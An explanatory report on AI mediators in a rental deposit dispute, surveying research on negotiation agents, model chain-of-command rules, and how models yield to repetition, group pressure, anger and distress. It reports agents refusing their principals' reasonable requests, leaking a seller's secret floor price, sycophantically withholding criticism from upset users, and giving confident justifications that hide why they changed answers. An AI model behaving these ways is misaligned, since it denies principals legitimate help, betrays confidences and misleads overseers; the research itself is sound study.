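A used-car sale illustrates how such an agent can fail. The seller will accept as little as $12,000 but tells the agent to keep that secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, take it or leave it. The agent gives in and weakens the seller's position by adding that the seller seems pretty motivated.

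Of 13 models, nine failed their principal in about 20% of runs or fewer. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%. These last three rarely leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing their principal's reasonable requests.

Li and Shi also wrote a prompt of seven rules that told the agent to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger. The prompt helped some models, but it could also make the agent suspicious of its own principal. In 12 runs designed to provoke this mistake, the agent wrongly refused its principal 9 times. Adding a line to each message that stated whether the reader was the principal or an outsider cut the wrong refusals to 3 of 12.

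The labels would help a mediating model keep Rowan's private channel separate from Lee's, but the rules would not suit mediation because they make the agent loyal to one side. A mediator that treated Rowan as its principal and Lee as a stranger would be Rowan's negotiator, and one that treated both as hostile strangers would learn very little about what either needed. A mediator could still fail in two of the same ways. If Lee has said in private that £350 would be enough, the mediator must not tell Rowan that, or even that Lee "just wants this over with", since Rowan could infer that Lee would accept a low offer.

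### What the developers' rules settle

A mediation company usually uses a model that another company trained, so the model comes with rules about whom it should obey. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a chain of command made up of OpenAI, the developers who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

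For a mediator built on such a model, the company's instructions therefore outrank anything that Rowan or Lee types. But Rowan and Lee are both users, so the ranking doesn't determine whom the mediator should follow if Rowan writes "propose £650" and Lee writes "propose £500". The company can prevent this clash by telling the model to treat the parties' demands as information to consider, not as instructions to follow.

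OpenAI explains the chain of command partly as a way to avoid training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. But when two users give opposite instructions, the model has to choose between them unless the developer has supplied a rule.

The October revision gives models more room for judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. The revision also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The examples concern a single user, but the warning also fits Lee's case. A mediator might correctly guess that Lee would gladly pay £150 to be rid of Rowan, but it should ask Lee before basing a proposal on that guess.

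The revised Spec's values include care, which Newsroom America summarises as covering attention to the people affected and respect for relevant professional norms. Impartiality is a professional norm for mediators, so the model's general rules already support a company's request for it. Mowshowitz notes that the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model, puts more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules of action. A deployer using a model trained this way still has to explain the mediator's role, because a person of good character behaves differently as Rowan's friend than as a neutral mediator.

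### What a deployer has to decide

The deployer should start by naming the principals, since the same model and the same two people can make up very different services.

| Service | Whose instructions count | What the model owes the others |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's own assistant negotiates with Lee | Rowan's | Honesty towards Lee, but no duty to get Lee a good deal |
| Software recommends to a bank's staff how to resolve a complaint | The bank's | An accurate account of the customer's case |
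| Software drafts an award for an arbitrator | The arbitrator's | An accurate summary of both parties' evidence |
| An AI mediator helps Rowan and Lee settle | The operator's on procedure, and each party's on their own offers and private information | The same honesty, confidentiality and attention for both |

People may misjudge whom an assistant serves. If a letting agency pays for a mediator that its tenants assume is neutral, the agency has to tell them that it is paying and whether it can change the mediator's instructions. The operator can decide how the process runs, but it should state openly that settling quickly is not a reason to favour one split over another.

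The next decision is what standing each principal has. A single ranking works in an office, but the confidential-information task in Muses-Bench offers a better pattern for mediation because permission there depends on the item, not the person's rank. Rowan and Lee each have sole authority over what they will accept and which of their own private facts the mediator may pass on. A settlement requires both of them to accept it, and neither can instruct the mediator about what the evidence supports, however firmly they insist.

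A mediator that gives two people equal standing should give the same weight to a similar fact or need from either of them, but it does not have to propose an equal split. If the evidence supported £700 for Rowan, a mediator that proposed £500 to seem balanced would be favouring Lee. The deployer also has to specify the baseline from which the mediator measures gains. Measuring from the evidence gives each person £500, whereas measuring from the tribunal costs in the earlier example would give Rowan £575.

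Finally, the deployer has to decide which duty takes priority when two conflict. If Lee would accept £350 and Rowan asks the mediator whether that is so, the mediator can't deny it without lying or confirm it without breaching confidentiality. Li and Shi recommend a general refusal over a specific one, because refusing to discuss a particular secret reveals that the secret exists. The mediator can tell both parties at the outset that it never discusses what the other would accept, and then repeat that answer whatever the true figure is.

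Stating each user's role and authority in the model's instructions may not be enough. Shu Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of the users, their roles and their authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

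## Checking for yielding to repetition, length and numbers

Shu Yang and colleagues suspected that a model may favour assertive wording and frequent speakers. They didn't test this, but conformity experiments come close to doing so. Conformity means changing an answer towards what others in the conversation assert. In these experiments, researchers ask a model a question, tell it what other participants answered, and count how often it gives up a right answer. The results are relevant to whether Rowan can gain by repeating himself or bringing friends who agree. Other experiments cover writing at greater length.

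### Asch's lines, with models as the subjects

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. Several others in the room, who were working for Asch, answered first, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The task was so easy that anyone who agreed with them was probably responding to the group rather than the lines. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people went along about 32% of the time, and that a single ally who gave the right answer cut this to 5.5%.

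People may go along with a group because they want it to accept them, or because they take its answer as evidence that they are wrong. Only the second reason has an obvious counterpart in a language model. It is also hard to rule out in a mediator, because other people's agreement sometimes is evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, repeated the experiment with 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone. It then saw the same question with a note that other AI assistants had answered it, followed by lines such as "I believe it is A." The researchers had invented these assistants and written their lines beforehand. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to the wrong one in those lines.

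| What the other assistants said | Broad-knowledge test | Hard science test | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three gave a wrong answer, one the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four did so and were "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four did so and added a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

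Numbers helped persuade the models, but the "absolutely certain" wording was less persuasive than a plain statement for at least 21 of the 23 models on every test. This goes against half of what Shu Yang and colleagues suspected, though the experiment tried only one way of sounding certain.

The one-line reason was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". That gives a model nothing to check, so it is pressure presented as a reason. It raised the average on the broad-knowledge test by only 2.1 points, with increases in just 14 of the 23 models. Still, Rowan would probably do better saying "this is the normal way to split a deposit" than "I'm absolutely sure".

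One assistant giving the right answer seems to help, since the rate was 7.5 points lower with three wrong assistants and a right one than with four wrong ones. Some of that drop may have come from having one fewer wrong assistant. Hussain and Nielbo also tried a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer, which made no reliable difference on the broad-knowledge test. So a friend of Lee's who only objects to Rowan's figure may not help much, but one who says "£500 each, because they paid half each" may help more.

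Results varied far more between models than between conditions. When four other assistants gave wrong answers on the broad-knowledge test, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat abandoned 1.8% of its right answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 83.7%. Resistance increased with a model's accuracy but not with its size. On the factual questions, models gave way most when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%), which are what deposit disputes are mostly about, and less when it was a person's name (59.8%).

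Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to change. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at the broad-knowledge answers that had stayed the same when one assistant was wrong. Four wrong assistants still reversed 14.7% of them.

### Taking the speaker away

An experiment like this presents a group and a repeated claim together, so it can't show which one influenced the model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two in tests of six small open-weight models on seven sets of questions. Each model answered, saw a short inserted text, and answered again. In the main condition, the text was the line "The answer is B" six times, with no mention of who had said it. B was the wrong answer that the model had originally found most likely. In other conditions, the same answer came from people or experts.

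| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting B, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same from named people in a chatty, hedged style | 66.8% |
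| The same from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity occurred even when the lines had no speaker. Lines attributed to numbered people had less effect than lines with no speaker, and giving those people names without the chatty style did not help either. Only attributing the lines to experts clearly increased the effect, and that increase almost disappeared when Hu and Qu hid the answer options. Rewording the six lines so that no two were alike barely changed the result, so a filter that deletes identical sentences would not protect a mediator from Rowan, who can easily reword a repeated claim.

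The text had more effect when it looked like evidence. Presenting B as a retrieved reference raised the rate at which models gave up right answers to 80.4%, about the same as with the expert panel. In a separate test, two of the models gave up 97.0% of their right answers when shown the bare lines, and still gave up 52.0% when told the text was an unrelated random string.

In the condition closest to a dispute, three of the six lines supported the right answer and three supported B. The models still gave up 44.3% of their right answers when the lines had no speaker. Giving each side the same number of lines reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

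We should not read the 66.5% as a forecast for a commercial mediator. Hu and Qu's models had at most 9 billion parameters, and Hussain and Nielbo's had at least 14 billion. The questions also differed, and Hu and Qu pushed the most tempting wrong answer. But pushing a random wrong answer reversed 60.7%, so how tempting the answer was explains little of the gap.

In both experiments the claims came from other participants or had no stated source, whereas Rowan is a user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared sources directly and found that the same unsupported claim swayed models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Rowan's own messages may therefore influence the mediator more than his friends' messages do, and an official-looking letter may influence it more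 than either. Lee is also a user, so being one gives Rowan an advantage only on points that Lee does not contest.

### Saying it six times or having six people say it

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using two of their models and two sets of questions. In one version the same line appeared several times with no speaker. In the other, each line came from a different named speaker.

| Right answers given up | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
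|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker each time | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One bare line moved these models the most, and repeating it made it slightly less effective. Hu and Qu suggest that a single line reads as a concise cue, while six identical ones start to look like tampering. Several speakers moved the models more than one speaker did, but six had no more effect than two. Similarly, when a single user pushed back, most of the models that yielded did so at the first push.

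This comparison does not include the case we care about most, in which one named person says the same thing several times, and it had nobody on the other side. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) include both in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, building or event, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. There was no true answer for the models to know, and they generally leaned towards the government's version.

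Schuster and colleagues then showed the social media user's table twice. All 13 models switched to preferring it, and the probability they gave to its answer rose by about 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user, so that two sources agreed, raised it by about 34 points. Naming both users above a single copy raised it by only about 6 points. The models responded much more to how many times the claim appeared than to how many people made it.

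Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not remove it. Giving them the option "Can't be answered" did not reliably help either. Nine of the 13 models gave that option a probability of 20% or less, although the answer could not be determined from the two tables.

Suppose Rowan says Lee stained the carpet, and Lee says the stain was there when they moved in. The mediator has two conflicting claims and no way to check them, as in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. If Rowan makes his claim in six messages and Lee answers once, the mediator may well start to treat Rowan's account as more likely. Most of that shift should come early. If the mediator shifts only after the sixth message, the cause is probably something else, such as a new fact in that message or a push to close the case. However,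 the models in these experiments are weaker than the best current ones, and choosing between two tables is much simpler than proposing a settlement.

### Frontier models and believable answers

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It used ten sentences with a missing word, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". Each model filled each blank 100 times, to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

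The effect depended mainly on what the group was recommending. When the group recommended a word the model already used sometimes, ten participants made the model choose it more often, by 49 percentage points. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and there was no rise for a word with a very different meaning. All six models followed this pattern, though the rise for words they sometimes used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

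Group size mattered less. One participant produced a 22-point rise in the first case. The effect grew as the group increased to five participants, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten.

Changing one suitable word for another is not an error, so these figures do not measure lost accuracy. But a settlement figure can also have several acceptable answers. If the mediator would sometimes propose £550 for Rowan on its own, a few relatives who agree on £550 might make it do so most of the time, while ten relatives who demand the whole £1,000 might have no effect. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could exploit this by suggesting a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test it, but Rowan's supporters could, for example, ask for £550, then £600, then £650.

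Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models in September, with seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label and 17.4% when the prompt described them as AI assistants like the model itself. The rate was 11.8% when the prompt described them as human, which is not reliably different from 13.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7%. An ally who gave the right answer did not help the models resist the majority as it had helped Asch's subjects, and the rate hardly changed when the ally had the same label as the majority.

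The AI label may soon matter in mediation because people increasingly use assistants to write for them. If Rowan's assistant and his friends' assistants all post in the case, the mediator might give their agreement slightly more weight than if people had written the same posts.

### Writing more

Length can sway a model even when the extra words add nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models that compare two answers and pick the better one, using 50 answers and a longer version of each that added elaboration but no new facts. Three of the judge models preferred the longer versions. The same models nearly always recognised when one answer was complete and the other had been cut short, so they favoured padding even though they could tell when length was useful.

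The evidence is more mixed when two sides argue against each other. Suttle and Lillis had judge models hear two advocates in real legal cases, and counted the separate arguments each side made. The side with more arguments won between 43% and 59% of the time, depending on the judge. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the 20 set-ups, and in three of those (Gemini 3 Pro at two settings and GPT-5.1 at one) the side with fewer arguments did better. So the side with more arguments does not win as a general rule, and some strong models may even favour the side with fewer. The arguments counted were distinct legal points, while Rowan's extra messages mostly repeat old ones.

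A party who stops replying may be at a greater disadvantage than one who replies briefly. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the losing side with no reply from the winning side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the conversation included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs in fewer than a fifth of cases either way, while several smaller models did so in more than half. Real judges had disagreed on these cases, so changing a decision was not necessarily a mistake.

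A mediator's earlier proposals normally stay in the conversation. If the mediator has proposed £500 and Rowan argues against that while Lee says nothing, it is in the same position as those judges. Suttle and Lillis think having two opposing parties largely removes the pull towards a single user, but this can only happen if both parties speak.

### What happens with people in the conversation

The experiments described so far used written scripts or models in place of people. The experiments with real people were not designed to test who wins. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision in which each member held part of the information, and compared two kinds of AI help with no help. The paper lists domination by a few voices among the problems that such help might solve, but the group members had no opposing interests. The disputants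 in Hale and Gratch's experiment had opposing interests, but the researchers did not make one side write more than the other.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three people decide how to divide money among charities. Adding an AI facilitator had little effect on how evenly people took part. The number of messages increased, but most of the extra ones came from the facilitator. An operator should not assume that adding a mediator will draw Lee out.

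The closest sign of the problem comes from *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions with an AI agent. The agent tended to affirm what people said, which inflated the dominant opinion. The researchers think this made members with flexible views work harder to avoid feeling outnumbered, while those with firm views had to restrain themselves to restore the balance. They offer this as a possible explanation for the effort people reported, not as a measured effect on the group's decisions.

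The number of people who hold a view also affects how well models summarise it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented minority opinions less well than the rest. It is reasonable for a short summary of many opinions to give common views more space, but in a mediation Lee's account is half of the dispute, no matter how many people have written in support of Rowan's.

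Repetition and numbers can sway models on questions with scripted participants, but we don't know how much more a real person gets from a mediator by writing three times as much as the other side.

### Three relatives against one

Suppose Rowan's mother, brother and cousin join the chat to say that Lee stained the carpet, and Lee's sister says that Lee did not. The mediator should weigh each person's account by how they know what happened, rather than by how many people agree with it.

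If the mediator starts with no view either way, and each witness who saw the carpet is right 70% of the time, each independent witness multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With three witnesses against one, Rowan's side is two ahead, so the odds that Lee stained the carpet are about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. But if Rowan's relatives all heard the story from the same person, they count as one witness at most. Lee's sister, if she saw the carpet herself, then brings the probability back to 50%.

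A mediator can find out which it is by asking each of them what they saw and when. It should ask Lee's sister the same question. If a relative writes only that Rowan deserves £650, the question doesn't apply, because that is an opinion.

Hu and Qu's results suggest that a model will not reliably make this distinction on its own. In their experiment, six lines with no stated source swayed models about as much as six people did.

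### What to look for in a log

A reviewer can check for repetition by counting how often each disputed claim appears, from each side, in the text that the model received, treating rewordings as repeats. This text can differ from the chat that the parties saw, because quoted replies, running summaries and case notes can copy a claim that Rowan made once into several places. The reviewer should do all the counting alone or follow one written rule, because two assistants who counted the arguments in 50 texts for Suttle and Lillis agreed on only one text.

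Another check is whether the mediator's notes still show who made each claim. "Rowan says that Lee stained the carpet" may become "Lee stained the carpet" in the notes, and later "the damage Lee caused". By then the claim is no longer attributed to Rowan and looks like an established fact, which is the kind of text that influenced Hu and Qu's models most. It also helps to search for phrases such as "as several people have noted", since those people may all be Rowan's relatives.

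The next step is to go through each change in the proposal and read everything that arrived since the previous one. A change counts as unexplained if those messages contain no new information. Several small unexplained changes in the same direction are more worrying than one, especially if Lee wrote nothing in between. A steady proposal doesn't prove good behaviour, because if the mediator read all of Rowan's messages before making its first offer, any effect of repetition is already in that offer.

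A mediator's own explanation is a poor guide to whether it has yielded. Hu and Qu asked their models to justify their answers after they had given up a right one on reading the lines with no speaker. Of the justifications, 95.0% argued from the content of the question and only 1.4% acknowledged having reconsidered. The models' confidence was no better as a warning, since they gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%. A mediator that has drifted to £650 because Rowan kept asking may therefore argue for that figure fluently and confidently without mentioning Rowan's repeated requests.

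## Checking for yielding to anger and distress

Rowan is furious as well as persistent, and his anger might influence a mediator in ways that repetition does not. People often make concessions to an angry opponent, and language models learn from what people write, so experiments on people are a sensible place to start. Models don't match the human results in every respect, though.

### What anger gets from people

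Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, tested two competing predictions about how one negotiator's anger affects the other. The other might get angry too and concede less, or might infer that the angry negotiator won't settle for little, and so concede more to avoid a breakdown.

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes the first experiment in detail. In it, 128 students in Amsterdam sold a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer they believed to be another student. The buyer was a program that made everyone the same series of offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read a note about the buyer's intentions that expressed anger, happiness or no emotion. Only the note varied, so any difference in the sellers' demands must have come from it. Sellers conceded more to the angry buyer than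 to the happy one.

The second experiment showed that this effect occurred because sellers used the buyer's anger to guess his limit, the worst deal he would accept. The effect disappeared when the buyer made large concessions, presumably because these revealed more about his limit than his mood did.

The same guess could move a mediator that has no tendency to please anyone. Suppose a mediator that tries only to settle as many disputes as possible estimates an 80% chance that Rowan would accept £500 and a 70% chance that Lee would accept £350. It proposes £500 each, which Lee is sure to accept. If an outburst lowers its estimate for Rowan to 60%, a split of £650 for Rowan and £350 for Lee becomes more likely to be accepted, and Lee loses £150. The mediator's arithmetic is correct, but it treated an angry message, which anyone can type, as good evidence of the least Rowan would accept.

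### When anger backfires

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found that anger worked only on people with poor alternatives. In one experiment people read about an angry negotiator, and in the other they negotiated face to face with someone advised to show either anger or no emotion. Lee should therefore be more likely to yield to Rowan's anger if a tribunal hearing would leave Lee with £300 rather than £450. A mediator credited only for settlements may be even more likely to yield, though neither experiment included a mediator.

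*A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* (Neuroscience News) reports that moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger because it seemed tough, while intense anger won less than moderate anger because it seemed inappropriate. ScienceBlog describes experiments in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one, but conceded more if the researchers had told them that showing anger was acceptable. Margaret Neale, a negotiation researcher, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) that a plain threat may work better than anger.

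Those experiments mostly concern people making deals, whereas disputants already have a grievance. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 text disputes between people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. Of these, 19% ended without a deal, compared with 3% in a similar collection of ordinary negotiations. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least. Buyers usually started out angrier. When sellers responded angrily, both sides tended to get angrier and the talks tended to fail, but when sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger tended to fade. Nobody assigned the sellers to stay calm, so some of the calm sellers may simply have had more reasonable buyers.

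In a direct dispute, anger is risky for Rowan because Lee may get angry too and walk out. An AI mediator could remove much of that risk, because it will not walk out and a service like Adri would show Lee only a polite version of Rowan's offer.

Even a good response to anger can favour the angry person. Smith School of Business' *How angry negotiators can do you a favour* reports that negotiators who face an angry counterpart look for more information and find more value for both sides than those who face a happy one. But the angry side gets more than its share of the gain. A mediator that asks Rowan why he is angry might similarly find a better deal for both parties and then give him most of the improvement.

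### Angry agents bargaining over products

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had five language models haggle over 350 real products, ranging from groceries to property. Each model negotiated only against itself, as both buyer and seller. The researchers gave each side one of five emotions or none, which made 36 pairings.

| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended in rejection | Seller's average price cut per round, as a share of the retail price |
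|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.7% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 8.3% |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 6.3% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 4.5% |

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, who then rejected almost every offer. Deal rates were low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the runs, so the seller would have lost money on any sale within that budget.

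The steep price cuts may partly reflect how short the talks were. Talks with angry buyers lasted about 6 turns on average, compared with nearly 14 for happy buyers. If sellers make their largest cuts early, shorter talks will show a larger average cut per turn even if anger has no effect. Angry buyers also closed too few deals for us to tell what price their anger would have earned them. Among buyers who closed deals, fearful ones got the largest average discount, at 17.4% compared with 10.1% for happy ones.

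The anger prompt also told the agent to "respond firmly", so firmness could have caused the breakdowns. Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with the emotion alone, and the averages hardly changed, at about 0.4% for angry buyers and 29% for happy ones. The breakdowns therefore didn't depend on the extra instruction, although a model playing an angry buyer may act firmly without it.

These results are limited evidence about mediation because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the two agents dealt with each other directly, and the buyer usually had the last word. An angry person may also behave differently from a model playing one. Rowan wants his money back and would probably accept the kind of concession that the angry agents refused. The failed deals therefore don't offset the concern that the sellers' price cuts raise for Lee.

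### Emotional wording on its own

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's emotion changes a model's answers when everything else stays the same. The researchers put one short emotional sentence before the questions in six standard tests. An angry sentence lowered DeepSeek's score on school mathematics from 94.97% to 94.77%. Of the four models with reported figures, GPT-OSS lost the most, from 94.67% to 92.87%. On medical questions, stronger wording such as "extremely angry" made little further difference. Effects varied more on questions about social situations, which are the most like a dispute, and the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

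So anger does not seem to disturb a model's reasoning much. But the angry sentences did not push for any particular answer, and Rowan's anger comes with a demand for £800. Yang and colleagues found that pushing for an answer with emotional wording worked slightly less well than simply repeating the answer. They used joy, despair, anxiety and relief instead of anger, so neither experiment tested an angry demand.

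Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found more worrying results in *SPINE*. They had a language model play a user who was sure of a false claim and kept arguing for it for up to 25 turns. After each reply, it chose one of 24 tactics and wrote the next challenge. The four commercial models endorsed the false claim within five turns on 25% to 51% of the 100 factual questions, and within 25 turns on 65% to 97%. On 2% to 8% of the questions, they did not state the correct position even at the start.

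Emotional appeals had the strongest link with yielding of any tactic. The model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used them. But the simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so earlier arguments may have caused some of that weakening. The simulated user also had to bring a new argument each time, so the rising failure rates don't show that Rowan could succeed by sending the same angry complaint 25 times. They do suggest that a test of two or three messages is too short for a service that allows 15 proposals.

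### Criticism that upset users don't hear

A mediator can also favour an upset person by leaving something out. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model received every post twice, once to assess the actions of "the narrator" and once to reply to it as a message from the user.

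When models had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they often did not tell the user so. This happened in 27.7% of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rising to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The opposite change was much rarer. Li and colleagues labelled the judgement each reply expressed and ignored its tone, so gentler wording of the same criticism did not count as a change.

They then told the models about the user's recent mood, either in the standing instructions or through an earlier remark from the user. This increased the withholding in most models, by 17 to 25 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been unpleasant at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical, but when told that the user had been feeling sad, it replied that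 some satisfaction was understandable. Models often became non-committal like this instead of openly taking the user's side.

The user's mood in these tests did not affect who was right. If a mediator behaves the same way in private chats, it may avoid telling a distressed Rowan that £800 is far too much while still telling Lee that £550 is a little high, so only Lee would lower their expectations. The roles could also be reversed, because a quieter person like Lee may well mention being lonely or distressed. Lee would then have a more pleasant conversation but might go to a tribunal without having heard about the weak points in their case. These are inferences, since the models in the tests had only one user and no settlement to propose.

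Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives operators a reason to test the friendliest model available before choosing it to calm people down. A prompt made models both firm and warm in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a model can be both, but operators can't assume that it will be.

### What AI mediators do with frustration

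Hale, Gratch and their colleagues have examined this in disputes over the same basketball jersey. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first reported that a GPT model would step in more often when disputants were frustrated or heading for a breakdown. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. GPT-4 read 1,782 finished disputes one exchange at a time and scored the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.51 for disputes that failed and 3.16 for those that settled. Scores were also higher when disputants reported more frustration.

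The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by the model and one by a novice human, without saying which was which. Of these, 71 chose the model's and 35 chose the human's. But the model had only suggested messages for old conversations, so nobody could see how the disputants would have reacted.

Hale and Gratch tested that with a live AI mediator and people playing the seller. Another model rated the emotions in each seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. After the AI mediator sent a message, the average rating fell from 0.24 to 0.18 for negative emotion and rose from 0.09 to 0.14 for positive emotion. Human mediators produced no significant change in either. Anger might have faded by itself, so the researchers also looked at disputes with no mediator, at the points where the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant change.

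The calmer mood did not clearly prevent breakdowns. Sellers or buyers walked away from 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% of those with no mediator and 58.0% of those with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether calming one party changes the terms

Nobody has measured whether AI mediators yield to anger and distress. Hale and Gratch had emotion ratings for the sellers and a score for how well each side did, but they did not report whether the sellers who calmed down most also got better terms. The buyer was always a language model, so they couldn't compare the effect on two upset people.

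How the mediator calmed people makes the question harder to answer. Each of its messages did about three things on average, such as acknowledging a point, asking for evidence and suggesting a deal. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered a choice between returning the jersey for a full refund and a package that included an apology and a 20% store credit. A seller who relaxed after such a message may have felt understood or may have liked the offer.

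Calming people could shift the terms in at least two ways. The mediator might learn that a better offer is the quickest way to calm Rowan, particularly if its operator rewards lower negative emotion. Like a reward for settlements, that reward would not measure which party gave something up to produce the improvement. The mediator might instead calm Rowan with words alone, but do so by accepting his account of the cleaning, and then rely on that account in its next proposal.

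Calming Rowan could also help Lee, because Rowan may then consider £500, which he would have rejected while angry. An operator should therefore check how the parties' feelings affect the proposal, rather than tell the mediator to ignore them.

### Comparing proposals before and after an outburst

A reviewer can mark each outburst in a log and compare the mediator's last proposal before it with the first one after it. As with repetition, a change does not count as yielding if new information explains it.

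Proposals also move when nobody is angry, so the reviewer needs to compare the mediator's responses to calm and angry messages. Suppose the mediator moves an average of £20 towards Rowan after his calm messages and £60 after angry ones that contain nothing new. The reviewer then needs to explain the £40 difference. The reviewer should make the same comparison for Lee, because a mediator that moves towards Rowan when he is angry but away from Lee when Lee is angry has a different fault from one that yields to anger from either party.

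A log can't show whether the mediator yielded to anger, because people also tend to get angry at bad proposals. If the mediator's last offer to Rowan really was too low, it may have been right to raise the next one. Replaying the case separates these possibilities. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays a conversation with the model's earlier answer unchanged, adds a line of pressure and asks for an answer again. The researchers used nine such lines, two of them insults. They also ran a control without the pressure line, since a model may change its answer just because someone has asked twice.

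In the deposit dispute, a tester would replay the case many times from the mediator's £500 proposal, with and without Rowan's outburst, keeping the invoice in both versions. Suppose the next proposal averages £560 for Rowan with the outburst and £530 without it. The outburst then accounts for £30 of the £60 increase, and the invoice and second request account for the rest. As in the "once and calmly" test, the version without the outburst should still include any fear that Rowan mentioned.

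### Separating tone from terms

A mediator should be free to change its tone after an outburst. The reviewer's job is to notice when something else changes with it.

| What the mediator writes after Rowan's outburst | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "I can see that the cleaning has made you angry." | Only the tone |
| "What happened with the cleaning?" (to both) | The mediator is looking for information |
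| "Rowan feels strongly, so could you go a little lower?" (to Lee) | The terms, because only Lee is under pressure to move |
| "I suggest £575 for Rowan, given the stress." | The terms |
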